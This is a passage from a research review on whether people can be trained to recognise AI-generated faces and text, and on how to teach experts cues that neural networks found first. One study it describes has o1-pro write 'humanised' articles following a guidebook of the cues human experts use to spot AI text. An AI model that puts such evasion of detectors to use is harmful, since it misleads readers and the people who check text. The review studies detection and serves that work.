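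These results suggest that feedback can help, but they give little evidence of how good someone could become with it. Hegdé's novices needed an average of about 1,190 answers to learn to recognise visible cancers. Correct labels are easy to get for AI images, so a course of that length would be simple to build, but nobody appears to have tested one.

### How cues lose their value

Malformed hands and mismatched earrings help people spot AI-generated images only while generators keep making those mistakes. The clues can vanish with a software update or a different prompt, according to Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*. StyleGAN's design also discourages obvious flaws, because its first network is trained to avoid any flaw that the second can detect. Rehman and colleagues warn that developers could use lessons like theirs to improve generators.

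Gray and colleagues offer some evidence of this change. An earlier study found that super-recognisers could detect StyleGAN2 faces better than chance, but untrained super-recognisers in the 2025 experiments were at chance with StyleGAN3 faces. The studies used different pictures, so the comparison is rough. Research on morphed photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use one passport, is a similar reason for caution. Training improved detection in a 2018 study where the images still had blurred hair and jawlines. In a later study, the researchers removed these artefacts and taught subtler signs, such as smooth skin, and the training had no effect.

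Artefacts can also disappear without any change in the generator, because people choose which images to use. Chen, Seo and colleagues made 5,000 StyleGAN3 faces for their experiment, but only 510 received a high-quality rating from at least two of the three researchers who checked them. A fraudster needs just one convincing face and can throw away the rest. In Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Amy Dawel gives this as one reason looking for a sixth finger or odd earrings has had limited success.

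Dawel and colleagues argue that overall qualities may remain useful cues for longer than artefacts, because generators have a built-in tendency to produce average faces. This is plausible, but someone could ask a generator for an asymmetrical, distinctive face, or generate many and keep the oddest. Dawel says the team still needs to find out whether the training works on faces from generators outside the StyleGAN family, and that it is working on making the benefits last.

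There is little other evidence that training carries over from one generator to another. Chen, Seo and colleagues trained people on StyleGAN3 faces and tested them on StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 faces, but the two generators are closely related and were trained on the same collection of photographs. The title of *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* indicates that skill at detecting AI-generated faces does not necessarily extend to voices.

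Feedback-only training is easier to update when a generator changes, because it needs only a new batch of images, whereas someone who teaches stated cues has to discover new cues. But the trainer needs access to the new generator, and learners may still meet images from other generators.

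## Training people to recognise AI-generated text

Correct labels are as easy to get for AI-generated text as for AI-generated images, but practice is slower because people need minutes to read an article and only seconds to judge an image of a face.

### Three short lessons

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) paid 780 online workers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five passages. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes, written by people or by one of two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 or its much larger successor GPT-3. Workers identified the source 58% of the time with GPT-2 but only 50% with GPT-3, which is chance. Their explanations most often concerned spelling, grammar or style, which GPT-3 handled well. Some workers took formal writing as a sign of a machine, and others as a sign of a person.

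The researchers then gave 1,170 new workers one of three lessons before the GPT-3 test. In the first, workers read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. In the second, they guessed the source of three example passages and saw the answer and a short explanation after each guess. In the third, they saw each example paired with a passage from the other source with the same opening, and picked the one written by the machine.

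| Lesson | AI passages caught | Human passages called AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% | 52% |
| Examples | 50% | 39% | 55% |
| Comparisons | 50% | 45% | 53% |

Only the lesson with examples was reliably better than no lesson, and only when the researchers combined the results for all three kinds of text. Error rates calculated here from the study's averages suggest that these workers became better at telling AI text from human text, and not just more suspicious, because they caught many more AI passages with only a few more false alarms. Still, they were correct only 55% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25.

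Three answers are far too few for workers to discover a cue by trial and error. The gain more likely came from the explanations, or from the surprise of seeing how well GPT-3 could write. After workers saw the examples, half of the reasons they gave concerned the content of a passage, up from a quarter, and fewer concerned what machines supposedly cannot do.

### A game with answers after every round

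In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), students on an artificial intelligence course got much more practice. They played a game in which each ten-sentence passage began with human writing and usually switched at some point to text from a language model, in most cases GPT-2. Students read one sentence at a time and stopped when they thought the machine-generated text had begun. The game then showed whether a human or the model had written each sentence. Students earned five points for stopping at the first machine-generated sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping too early.

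Over 21,646 rounds, students found the exact sentence 23% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Some of their mistakes were probably due to haste, because they averaged only 2.75 points out of five even when the researchers made a passage switch to an unrelated news article.

All the students saw the answers, but only one of the two groups improved with practice. The first group received extra course credit for playing for 30 minutes, whatever their score, and their scores did not rise with the number of rounds played (a correlation of −0.06). The second group earned credit in proportion to their points and received a guide to the errors that language models make, and their scores rose with practice (a correlation of 0.42).

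Feedback alone was evidently not enough for students who were offered no reward, but the experiment cannot show whether the guide or the reward made the difference. The groups also came from different sections of the course. At the average score, full credit took about 240 rounds, so the rewarded students had a reason to practise longer. In a survey at the end, having read the guide predicted a student's score better than any other answer did, though keen students were probably more likely to read it.

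### Feedback and confidence

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested feedback more directly in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*. They showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of texts from many genres, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and asked which was which. The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn the answer after every pair or to get no feedback until the end. As in the side-by-side test with faces, participants could not raise their scores by growing more suspicious, because every pair contained exactly one AI text.

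People who received immediate feedback became more accurate. Many started with wrong ideas about AI text, such as how rigid its style is or how easy it is to read, and feedback helped correct these ideas. It also improved their sense of when they were right. People without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident, a problem that largely disappeared in the feedback group.

It is useful for people to learn to recognise when they cannot tell whether a text is AI-generated, even if their accuracy barely changes. Suppose two readers are each right 60% of the time. The first is equally sure of every answer. The second is sure about a quarter of the texts, gets 90% of those right, and knows that the rest are guesses. A teacher or editor could act on the second reader's confident verdicts and ignore the others, but could do little with the first reader's. Kahneman and Klein warned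 against treating confidence as a sign of accuracy, but this experiment suggests that feedback can make confidence a more reliable sign.

The same ability to tell AI-generated from human text gives a higher score on pairs than on single texts. Readers with a d′ of 1 will get 76% of pairs right but only 69% of single texts, and a teacher usually has a single essay to judge.

Other evidence on practice is mixed. *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a 2024 review, cites a study in which teachers of English as a second language improved from 61% to 67% after brief exposure and self-training. In *TURING* (2026), readers improved with practice by only 0.1% to 0.2%, which the researchers call practically negligible. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that accuracy on news articles rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements before people tired. But its 1,054 participants averaged about two judgements each,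 so this finding must rest on a small minority of them. Overall, participants could not tell AI articles from human ones.

### Five readers who were almost never wrong

Knowing a subject well does not seem to help people much in recognising AI-generated text about it. In one study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5. In other studies in the review, running coaches often could not identify AI training plans, and surgeons who review papers had trouble recognising AI abstracts in their own field.

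Familiarity with AI may matter more. Researchers at Villanova University gave Americans one story by a published author and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was which. Participants were right 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another, according to TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania*. People who knew AI tools well did better, while those who considered themselves knowledgeable about literature did not. The study used only three stories of each kind, so the averages may depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

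Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report the best human performance in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They first asked five people to judge 60 non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o. Four of the five, who never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, classified almost every article correctly.

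To find more people like the fifth, the researchers recruited ten professional writers and editors who often used language models. They tested them on five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those then scored 90% or more on the full set. The five "experts" in the rest of the study were these four and the original top scorer. Their results show how good some people can get, while a typical frequent user may be considerably worse. (The five-article test was short and hard, so some who failed it might have done well on the full set.)

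The experts then judged four new sets of 60 articles, including articles from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The researchers also tried two ways of disguising AI text. For one set, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. For another, o1-pro wrote "humanised" articles, following instructions to avoid the signs the experts had learned to look for.

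| AI articles | Caught by majority vote | Caught by the average expert | Caught by the weakest expert | Human articles flagged by the average expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 87% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 80% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 87% | 4% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 79% | 17% | 3% |
| o1-pro, humanised | 100% | 74% | 0% | 7% |

The majority vote of the five readers was wrong about one of the 300 articles. It flagged none of the 150 human-written articles as AI-generated, though with a sample of that size the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. Voting helps a lot when people make different mistakes. If five readers were each right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right 99% of the time.

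These experts tended to make different mistakes because they looked for different things. One noticed that most of the GPT-4o and Claude articles included someone called Emily or Sarah. Another judged whether the quotations sounded natural. The expert who did worst on the o1-pro articles treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. This worked until o1-pro began to use them. The expert then missed 25 of 30 o1-pro articles, and later all 30 of the humanised ones.

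### What the experts said they noticed

Unlike the chick sexers of the popular story, these experts could explain their judgements at length. About 53% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as "testament" and "crucial", and 36% mentioned sentence structure, such as listing things in threes. Grammar, originality and the style of quotations each came up in 22% to 25% of explanations. The four poor readers had also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any unusual word. They also wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines.

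Experts can give sincere but wrong accounts of how they sort things, as Edmunds and colleagues found with lines on a screen. The humanised articles provide a partial check on such accounts. Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list their cues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it. Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of these articles. Either o1-pro followed the guidebook poorly, or the experts could recognise more than they had listed, or both. The experts still found familiar signs, but they also noticed new ones, such as how often the articles gave people titles like "Dr." and "Prof."

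GPT-4o caught 71% of the AI articles without the guidebook and 76% with it, which was still below expert level. With the guidebook, it also flagged slightly more human articles as AI. It caught almost none of the humanised articles in either case.

### Whether the skill came from feedback

The experts received no feedback during the study, so they must have acquired most of their skill beforehand. People who use a language model for writing know which text it produced, which makes every draft a labelled example. Someone who requests ten drafts each working day will see about 2,500 a year, roughly twice as many examples as Hegdé's learners needed to recognise visible cancers.

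But these users know the text is AI-generated before they read it, so this is observational training, which did worse than feedback in Edmunds and colleagues' experiments. An editor who suspects that a client's draft is AI-generated might ask, but a client who used AI may deny it. If everyday use does teach people to recognise AI-generated text, it is probably because they see a very large number of labelled examples and because editing makes them look closely at what is wrong with a sentence. One of the four poor readers used language models every day, but not for writing.

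Labels seem to matter too. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Chein and colleagues in which exposure to a mixture of human and AI text online did not improve detection and may have made AI text seem more human. Readers seldom learn which online posts a machine wrote. In the same study, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems was strongly associated with detection.

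That last result suggests that talent may also explain the experts' skill. People with a good ear for prose may become editors, and might spot AI text quickly with little practice. Russell and colleagues chose their experts by their scores, so the study cannot separate talent from experience. A trial that gave labelled drafts to randomly chosen non-users for several months could do so.

Frequent users may also fail to apply the skill unless asked. Samoa News' *Most people do not realize* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read AI-generated personal messages, such as an apology. When the researchers did not say who had written a message, heavy AI users were no more suspicious than anyone else.

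### How long the cues last

The experts' skill carried over fairly well between 2024 models. Four had never used Claude, and three of them caught at least 97% of its articles. The fourth, who relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses, caught 80% of the Claude articles but also flagged 30% of the human-written articles in that set as AI-generated.

Recent studies of people provide little evidence about newer models. The Villanova study drew press coverage in 2026, but its stories came from "ChatGPT 4.0", according to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine*. The comparisons in *Can Humans Tell?* included GPT-4o and some much smaller models. It is therefore uncertain how well Russell and colleagues' experts would recognise text from current models.

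Current models still leave signs in their writing that another model can detect. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), language models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. GPT-4o was right 55% of the time, and the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94%. People might learn to recognise some of the same signs, but a model may rely on statistical patterns that no reader would notice.

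Someone determined to remove the signs of AI writing can probably do so. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared imitations of authors by ordinary AI models with imitations by models trained further on those authors' books. The further training reduced the share flagged by Pangram, a commercial detector, from 97% to 3%. Readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human passages to the ordinary models' imitations, but they preferred the further-trained models' imitations to the human passages. They were judging quality and style, not guessing the source, so this is only indirect evidence that the imitations would have fooled them.

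### False accusations

People and software that check for AI text can harm writers by mistaking human work for AI output. Suppose a teacher receives 100 essays, ten of them written by AI. With the average error rates of Russell and colleagues' experts, the teacher would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly accuse five students. With the error rates of the four poor readers, the teacher would catch about six and wrongly accuse 47. The poor readers were nearly as confident as the experts, with an average certainty rating of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4.

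Actual error rates could be higher, because Russell and colleagues used professionally edited journalism. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters gave a definite verdict on 18 human-written texts and called 13 of them AI. The sample is tiny, but the raters were evidently following misleading cues, since they also called 10 of 13 AI texts human.

Some writers are more likely than others to have their work mistaken for AI-generated text. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a test in which seven automatic detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. When the researchers used AI to revise the essays, the figure fell to 12%. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) collects reports from autistic people who were falsely accused of using AI, including a student who thought her "formulaic" style was to blame. These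 individual accounts do not show how common the problem is, but a reader who has learned that AI writing is formulaic would be likely to mistake such a style for AI.

Outside experiments, nobody may ever establish whether a text was written by AI. Readers accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, and a detection tool's result supported the accusation, but the publisher's own check was inconclusive, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) leaves open whether Amazon reviewers who make such accusations are recognising AI text or misjudging human writers. Accusers get no reliable feedback, so they could grow more confident without becoming more accurate. Many texts also mix human and AI writing, so they can't be correctly labelled as just one or the other.

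### Recognising a machine and recognising a mistake

Spotting text from older models often meant spotting errors. Dugan and colleagues' students scored best when they stopped at a sentence because it defied common sense, contradicted an earlier sentence or was irrelevant. In a recipe, for example, an instruction to add cream was a sign of AI text if cream was not among the ingredients. Bad grammar was the least reliable reason for stopping.

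Russell and colleagues' experts relied much more on style. The researchers did not study whether the articles were accurate, because accuracy did not seem to be an important cue for these readers. A word like "testament" can suggest that a model wrote a paragraph, but it appears in both true and false paragraphs. Human writers make factual errors too. An overseer reviewing a model's answers already knows that a machine wrote them all, so even a perfect ability to recognise AI text would not help them find the wrong answers.

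## Teaching experts cues first found by machines

The people who could recognise AI-generated text had found their cues themselves, but sometimes a machine finds a cue first. A neural network trained on enough labelled images can learn to sort them in a way that no expert knew was possible, but nobody can read the cue directly from the network's millions of internal numbers. To teach the cue to people, researchers must either work out what it is or find examples that show it clearly. They have tried this with photographs of the eye, slides of colon cancer and chess positions.

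### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They knew of no visible difference between men's and women's retinas. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network trained on about 1.8 million images could predict a patient's sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97.

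Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated this. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) then reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, using software that lets doctors train a network without writing code.

Poplin's team had made heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. The maps highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the images the team examined, and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps showed doctors where to look, but not which differences to look for. Biederman and Shiffrar could see the difference between male and female chicks once an expert circled the bead in photographs. But ophthalmologists look at the optic disc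 every day and had not noticed a difference between the sexes, perhaps because it is slight and exists only on average.

A Japanese team led by Yamashita measured the retina instead. A formula that combined several measurements, such as the angles of the vessels, had an AUC of 0.78, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Parameters and Diseases From Ophthalmic Imaging*. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, object that the team tested about 40 measurements on one set of images without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the 40 differed between the sexes, about two would appear to by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. The measurements also came from clinical knowledge, so they may be unrelated to what the networks use.

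### From heat map to testable cue

Delavari and colleagues used the network's behaviour to form hypotheses, then tested them on new images. They first trained their own network on about 3,300 photographs. They left out diseased eyes because a network could otherwise predict a patient's sex from diseases that are more common in men or women. With so few images, its AUC was only 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another.

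They then made heat maps and had software alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "more male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The researchers used these pictures to write 14 predictions, such as that men's vessels have more branches.

Nine of the 14 predictions held in a set of 100 photographs that were new to the network. The researchers tested those nine on another 400, and five held again. The table gives the difference between the male and female averages, in standard deviations, for those five and for two that failed.

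| Feature | First 100 images | Next 400 images | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of vessel junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area covered by vessels, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darkness of the area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
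| Size of the vessel-free zone at the centre of vision | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

Every difference shrank in the larger set. In a small sample, a feature passes the test only if its measured difference is large, so the differences that pass tend to be exaggerated by chance. A teacher who had relied on only the first 100 images would have taught optic disc size as one of the better cues.

### Fifteen minutes of training

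Delavari and colleagues then taught the surviving features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Each person first took a test without feedback, in which they saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and chose the man's. They then watched a short presentation that described and illustrated the features, and practised on 50 more pairs with feedback. This lesson took about 15 minutes. Finally, they took another 100-pair test without feedback.

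| Share of pairs correct (chance: 50%) | Ophthalmologists | People without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| During practice with feedback | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| After training | 65.9% | 66.2% |

Both groups began at chance and improved by about 14 percentage points. A score of 66% on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6, or 61% correct on single photographs. The AUC is the share of pairs that a judge ranks correctly, so the participants' scores can be compared with those of the networks. The participants did about as well as the researchers' own network did on the harder of its two test sets, but far worse than Poplin's network.

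Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage before or after the lesson. Delavari and colleagues compare this with Biederman and Shiffrar's novices, who learned to judge photographs of chicks from a one-page lesson, and suggest that the hard part is finding the cue. This may be right for sex, which ophthalmologists have no reason to judge from a retina. But knowing what normal retinas look like could still help an expert with a new sign of disease.

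Everyone had both the descriptions and practice, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The measurements suggest that the descriptions don't fully explain the participants' accuracy. The difference between the male and female averages acts as a d′ for each feature. Even if the five features were unrelated and a reader combined them perfectly, the figures from the 400 images would give a d′ of about 0.55, or 65% of pairs correct. The real limit for those features is lower, since four of them describe the same vessels, and the participants had to judge them by eye. But they got 66% correct. Either they noticed something else during the 50 practice pairs, or the test images happened to show clearer differences than the 400.

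Scores also fell between practice and the final test soon afterwards. The practice pairs may have been easier, or people may have become less careful once nobody was correcting them. The study did not test people on a later day, so whether the skill lasted is unknown. No group took the test twice without training, but practice at the test is unlikely to explain a gain of 14 points by people who started at chance and were not given the test answers.

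### Tumour cells beside fat

Sex was a convenient test case because almost every patient's record includes it, but telling a patient's sex from a retina has little medical use. The second example is predicting how long a patient with colon cancer is likely to live, which can help doctors decide who should have chemotherapy after surgery.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III cancer. It learned from the slides and the patients' outcomes, without a list of features to look for. On two other sets of patients, its AUC for predicting who would die of the disease within five years was 0.70 and 0.69. Its score also added information to nine factors that doctors already used.

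To find out what the network was responding to, the researchers used a second network, which measures how similar two images are, to sort small patches of tissue into groups that looked alike. The mix of groups on a patient's slides explained 73% to 80% of the variation in the first network's risk scores. The group most strongly linked to high risk showed clusters of abnormal-looking tumour cells right beside fat cells. People who were later asked to pick out this feature did so with 87% to 95.5% accuracy. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes the sequence as training a model without specifying which features to use, probing it, and then testing whether a feature found this way predicts survival.

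The last step needed pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L’Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) tested two, who had eight and 12 years of experience with this kind of tissue. The pathologists studied and discussed example patches from the original work, looked at the feature at several magnifications, and reviewed some old cases together to agree on a scale. Each then separately examined all the slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital, using an ordinary microscope and without knowing the patients' outcomes. For each patient, they recorded whether the feature was absent, in one place, in several places or widespread.

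They chose the same one of the four scores in 72% of cases. They agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90% of cases, a kappa of 0.69. This compares well with agreement on older signs that pathologists use in colon cancer. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for the invasion of small vessels by tumour cells on routinely stained slides.

The pathologists discussed the cases they disagreed on and settled on one score for each before anyone compared the scores with survival. Six years into follow-up, 40 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died (63%), compared with 71 of the other 195 (36%). After adjusting for the stage of the cancer, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without the feature, with a margin of error from 1.23 to 2.85. Adjusting for age, sex and several properties of the tumour reduced the figure to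 1.79.

Patients with the feature in one place or several places did no worse than patients without it. The planned main analysis counted "several places" as positive, which diluted the result to 1.55. Only 36 patients died from the cancer itself, and the main analysis of those deaths was not statistically reliable.

This is good evidence that the pathologists learned something real, but nobody tested how pathologists would have scored the slides without the training, so it isn't a before-and-after comparison. The agreement may also be higher than other pathologists would reach, because the two had set the scale together and both co-wrote the study. L’Imperio and colleagues accept that broader reproducibility has not yet been established.

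### Whether people had already found it

Pathologists may also have found this feature by looking through microscopes. A group in Augsburg had described areas where tumour cells touch fat directly, which they call SARIFA. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser et al., 2024), a joint paper by researchers from both groups, compares the two features. They overlap substantially, according to the 2026 meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*.

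The overlap makes the case a weaker example of a machine detecting what people could not. But it makes the cue more believable, since an error in one team's slides or software would be unlikely to lead a different team using microscopes to the same cue. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) provides further support for the cue from more than 4,000 patients in four international groups. Tumours in direct contact with fat were more common among the patients whom a deep-learning model rated as high risk.

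### Chess ideas without names

Chess programs have been stronger than people for decades, so people should have plenty to learn from them. DeepMind's AlphaZero became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. Their study is a rare recent case in which researchers measured what people learned from a machine's internal workings.

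AlphaZero's network turns each position it evaluates into long lists of numbers. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, represented by a set of weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find the weights, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero selected with a worse line from its search. They looked for a set with as few nonzero weights as possible that consistently gave the selected line a higher score.

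This produces many candidates, most of which would not help a student. The researchers therefore tested each concept on a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero. They trained this "student" on positions where the concept scored highest, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in other positions with the same concept. They kept the concept only if this training worked better than training on random positions. They also discarded concepts that seemed to be present in human games already, keeping only those that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from games between people.

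The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions that illustrated several concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, including the moves it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, which the researchers had no names for. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the scores.

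| Grandmaster | Before seeing solutions | After, on new positions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | +42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | +25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | +17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | +6 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the tests were small. The percentages are consistent with 12 positions for each of the first three grandmasters and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the fourth grandmaster got only one more position right, and the group went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. If the positions were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 40. Positions that share a concept are not fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than that.

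A larger problem is the lack of a human control group. The grandmasters may have improved because the second set of positions was easier than the first, or because they learned something more general than the concepts. Someone who has just seen a dozen solutions by AlphaZero might conclude that the answer is usually a move most players would dismiss, and start looking for such moves. When the researchers taught the weaker program, they addressed this problem by also training it on random positions. The equivalent for people would be a second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions chosen at random. If they improved just as much, the careful selection of examples would have made no difference.

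Schut and colleagues present the work as a small proof of concept, and even four top grandmasters are hard to recruit. A trial with a few hundred strong club players would be much easier to organise, although some of the ideas might be too difficult for them.

### Naming the cue, showing examples and giving answers

The three studies used different mixtures of teaching methods.

| | Described the cue | Showed selected examples | Let learners try and then see the answer |
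|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from the retina | Yes | Yes | 50 pairs |
| Tumour cells beside fat | Yes | Yes | No, but the pathologists compared their scores on practice cases |
| AlphaZero's concepts | No | Yes | One set of positions, answers seen afterwards |

None of the studies compared one method with another, so the table cannot show which works best. That probably depends more on the cue than on any general rule. "Tumour cells beside fat" briefly describes something a pathologist can point to. The words would still mean little to someone who had not seen examples, which fits Brooks and Hannah's work on stated cues, and L'Imperio and colleagues relied heavily on pictures. But with the description, two experienced people could reach good agreement after studying a limited set of examples.

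Some cues found by machines may be impossible to describe accurately. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* used the same approach to predict whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The strongest group of patches mostly showed inflamed fat, similar to the feature Wulczyn and colleagues had found. The researchers warn that such a group can contain several different structures, so there may be no precise definition that fits every patch. A teacher could still show students the patches so that they learn to recognize the resemblance.

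The retinal cues are easy to name but hard to apply from a description alone. A student who has heard that men's vessels have more branches does not know how many branches is a lot, and the sexes overlap so much that any single photograph may be an exception. Practice with feedback can teach the student where to set the cutoff. Researchers could easily measure how much the description adds to practice, because sex is recorded for nearly every retinal photograph. They could randomly assign people to receive the description, the practice, both or neither, and test them again a month later.

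Feedback on real outcomes would teach the colon cancer cue much less efficiently. Suppose a pathologist predicted that every patient in the Italian study with the widespread feature would die within six years, and that everyone else would live. These predictions would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 56% for predicting that everyone would live. A pathologist would need many cases to notice the advantage, and would wait six years for each answer. The network could pick out the cue because its training set already contained thousands of outcomes. For weak cues with slow outcomes, the only practical method is probably to have a machine find the cue and then show people examples of it.

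Showing people a machine's explanations while they work does not necessarily teach them. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for early diabetic eye disease first without help, then with the model's answer, and then with boxes around the areas that had influenced it. The study measured how well they did with this help. Measuring what they had learned would have required testing them again without it, on new images.

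New cues to teach may also be scarce. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that looks for anything unusual in retinal images without being told what disease looks like. So far the software has mainly found signs that eye specialists already knew, and it works best on signs with strong contrast and clear edges.

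### When the cue belongs to the dataset

A network will use anything in its training images that helps it get the right answer, including features unrelated to the patient's body. If a hospital photographed most of its male patients with a newer camera, a network could learn to recognise the camera. Ng, Masarone and colleagues (2023) warn more generally in *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* that machine learning can find an answer that fits one group of patients and fails in others.

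Testing people on the cue does not protect against this. If the test images come from the same hospital, people who have learned to recognise the camera will do well, and their improvement after training will look like evidence that the cue is real. A similar doubt arose about the study by Raat and colleagues, because the normal and early-cancer mammograms shown to novices came from different sources.

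The best check is to try the cue on images from elsewhere. Korot and colleagues' network was right on 86.5% of images from the collection it had trained on and 78.6% of images from an eye hospital. Most of the drop came from patients with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, where accuracy was only 69.4%. On healthy eyes from the hospital it was 85.4%. The network was therefore probably not relying on a quirk of the original collection, and part of its signal may come from the fovea. Delavari and colleagues used a less demanding check. They tested their 14 predictions on 500 new photographs, but these came from the same Vancouver hospital as a third of the images used to develop the network.

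Networks that estimate a patient's age from the retina lose more accuracy when tested on outside datasets. The 2022 review reports that they explained 74% to 92% of the variation in age within their own datasets. One team also tested its network on outside datasets, where it explained only 36% to 63%.

A cue can also be real but indicate something other than what the teacher thinks. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, trained networks on retinal images from 3,000 people in Qatar. One network predicted testosterone levels by recognising sex, which was enough to produce a good score because men have much more testosterone than women. A doctor who learned that network's cue could not tell from it which of two men had the lower level.

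The retinal signs of sex could reflect something else, such as body size. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* compared an index of how male or female a retina looks with height and eye length among people on the Japanese island of Kumejima. If body size explained the signs, they would tend to misclassify tall women and short men, and they might work less well in a population of different build.

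The colon cancer feature has passed stricter tests than the retinal ones, because the pathologists in Italy worked with patients from a different hospital and country. It is less certain what the feature means. Wulczyn and colleagues considered whether it might reflect obesity or the way the edge of the tumour grows, and noted that differences in treatment could distort any link with survival. The studies in the 2026 meta-analysis cannot settle this, because they all used past cases. A pathologist can use the feature to estimate risk without knowing why it works, but a doctor who chose a treatment because of it would be assuming a cause that nobody has established.

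A machine's cue can be a poor guide for people in chess too. AlphaZero may choose a move because it can calculate the difficult play that follows. A grandmaster who learns to choose the same move must then handle that play alone, and might do better with a simpler plan. Schut and colleagues counted how often the grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero, but did not measure how often they went on to win.

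## Training overseers to spot flawed AI outputs

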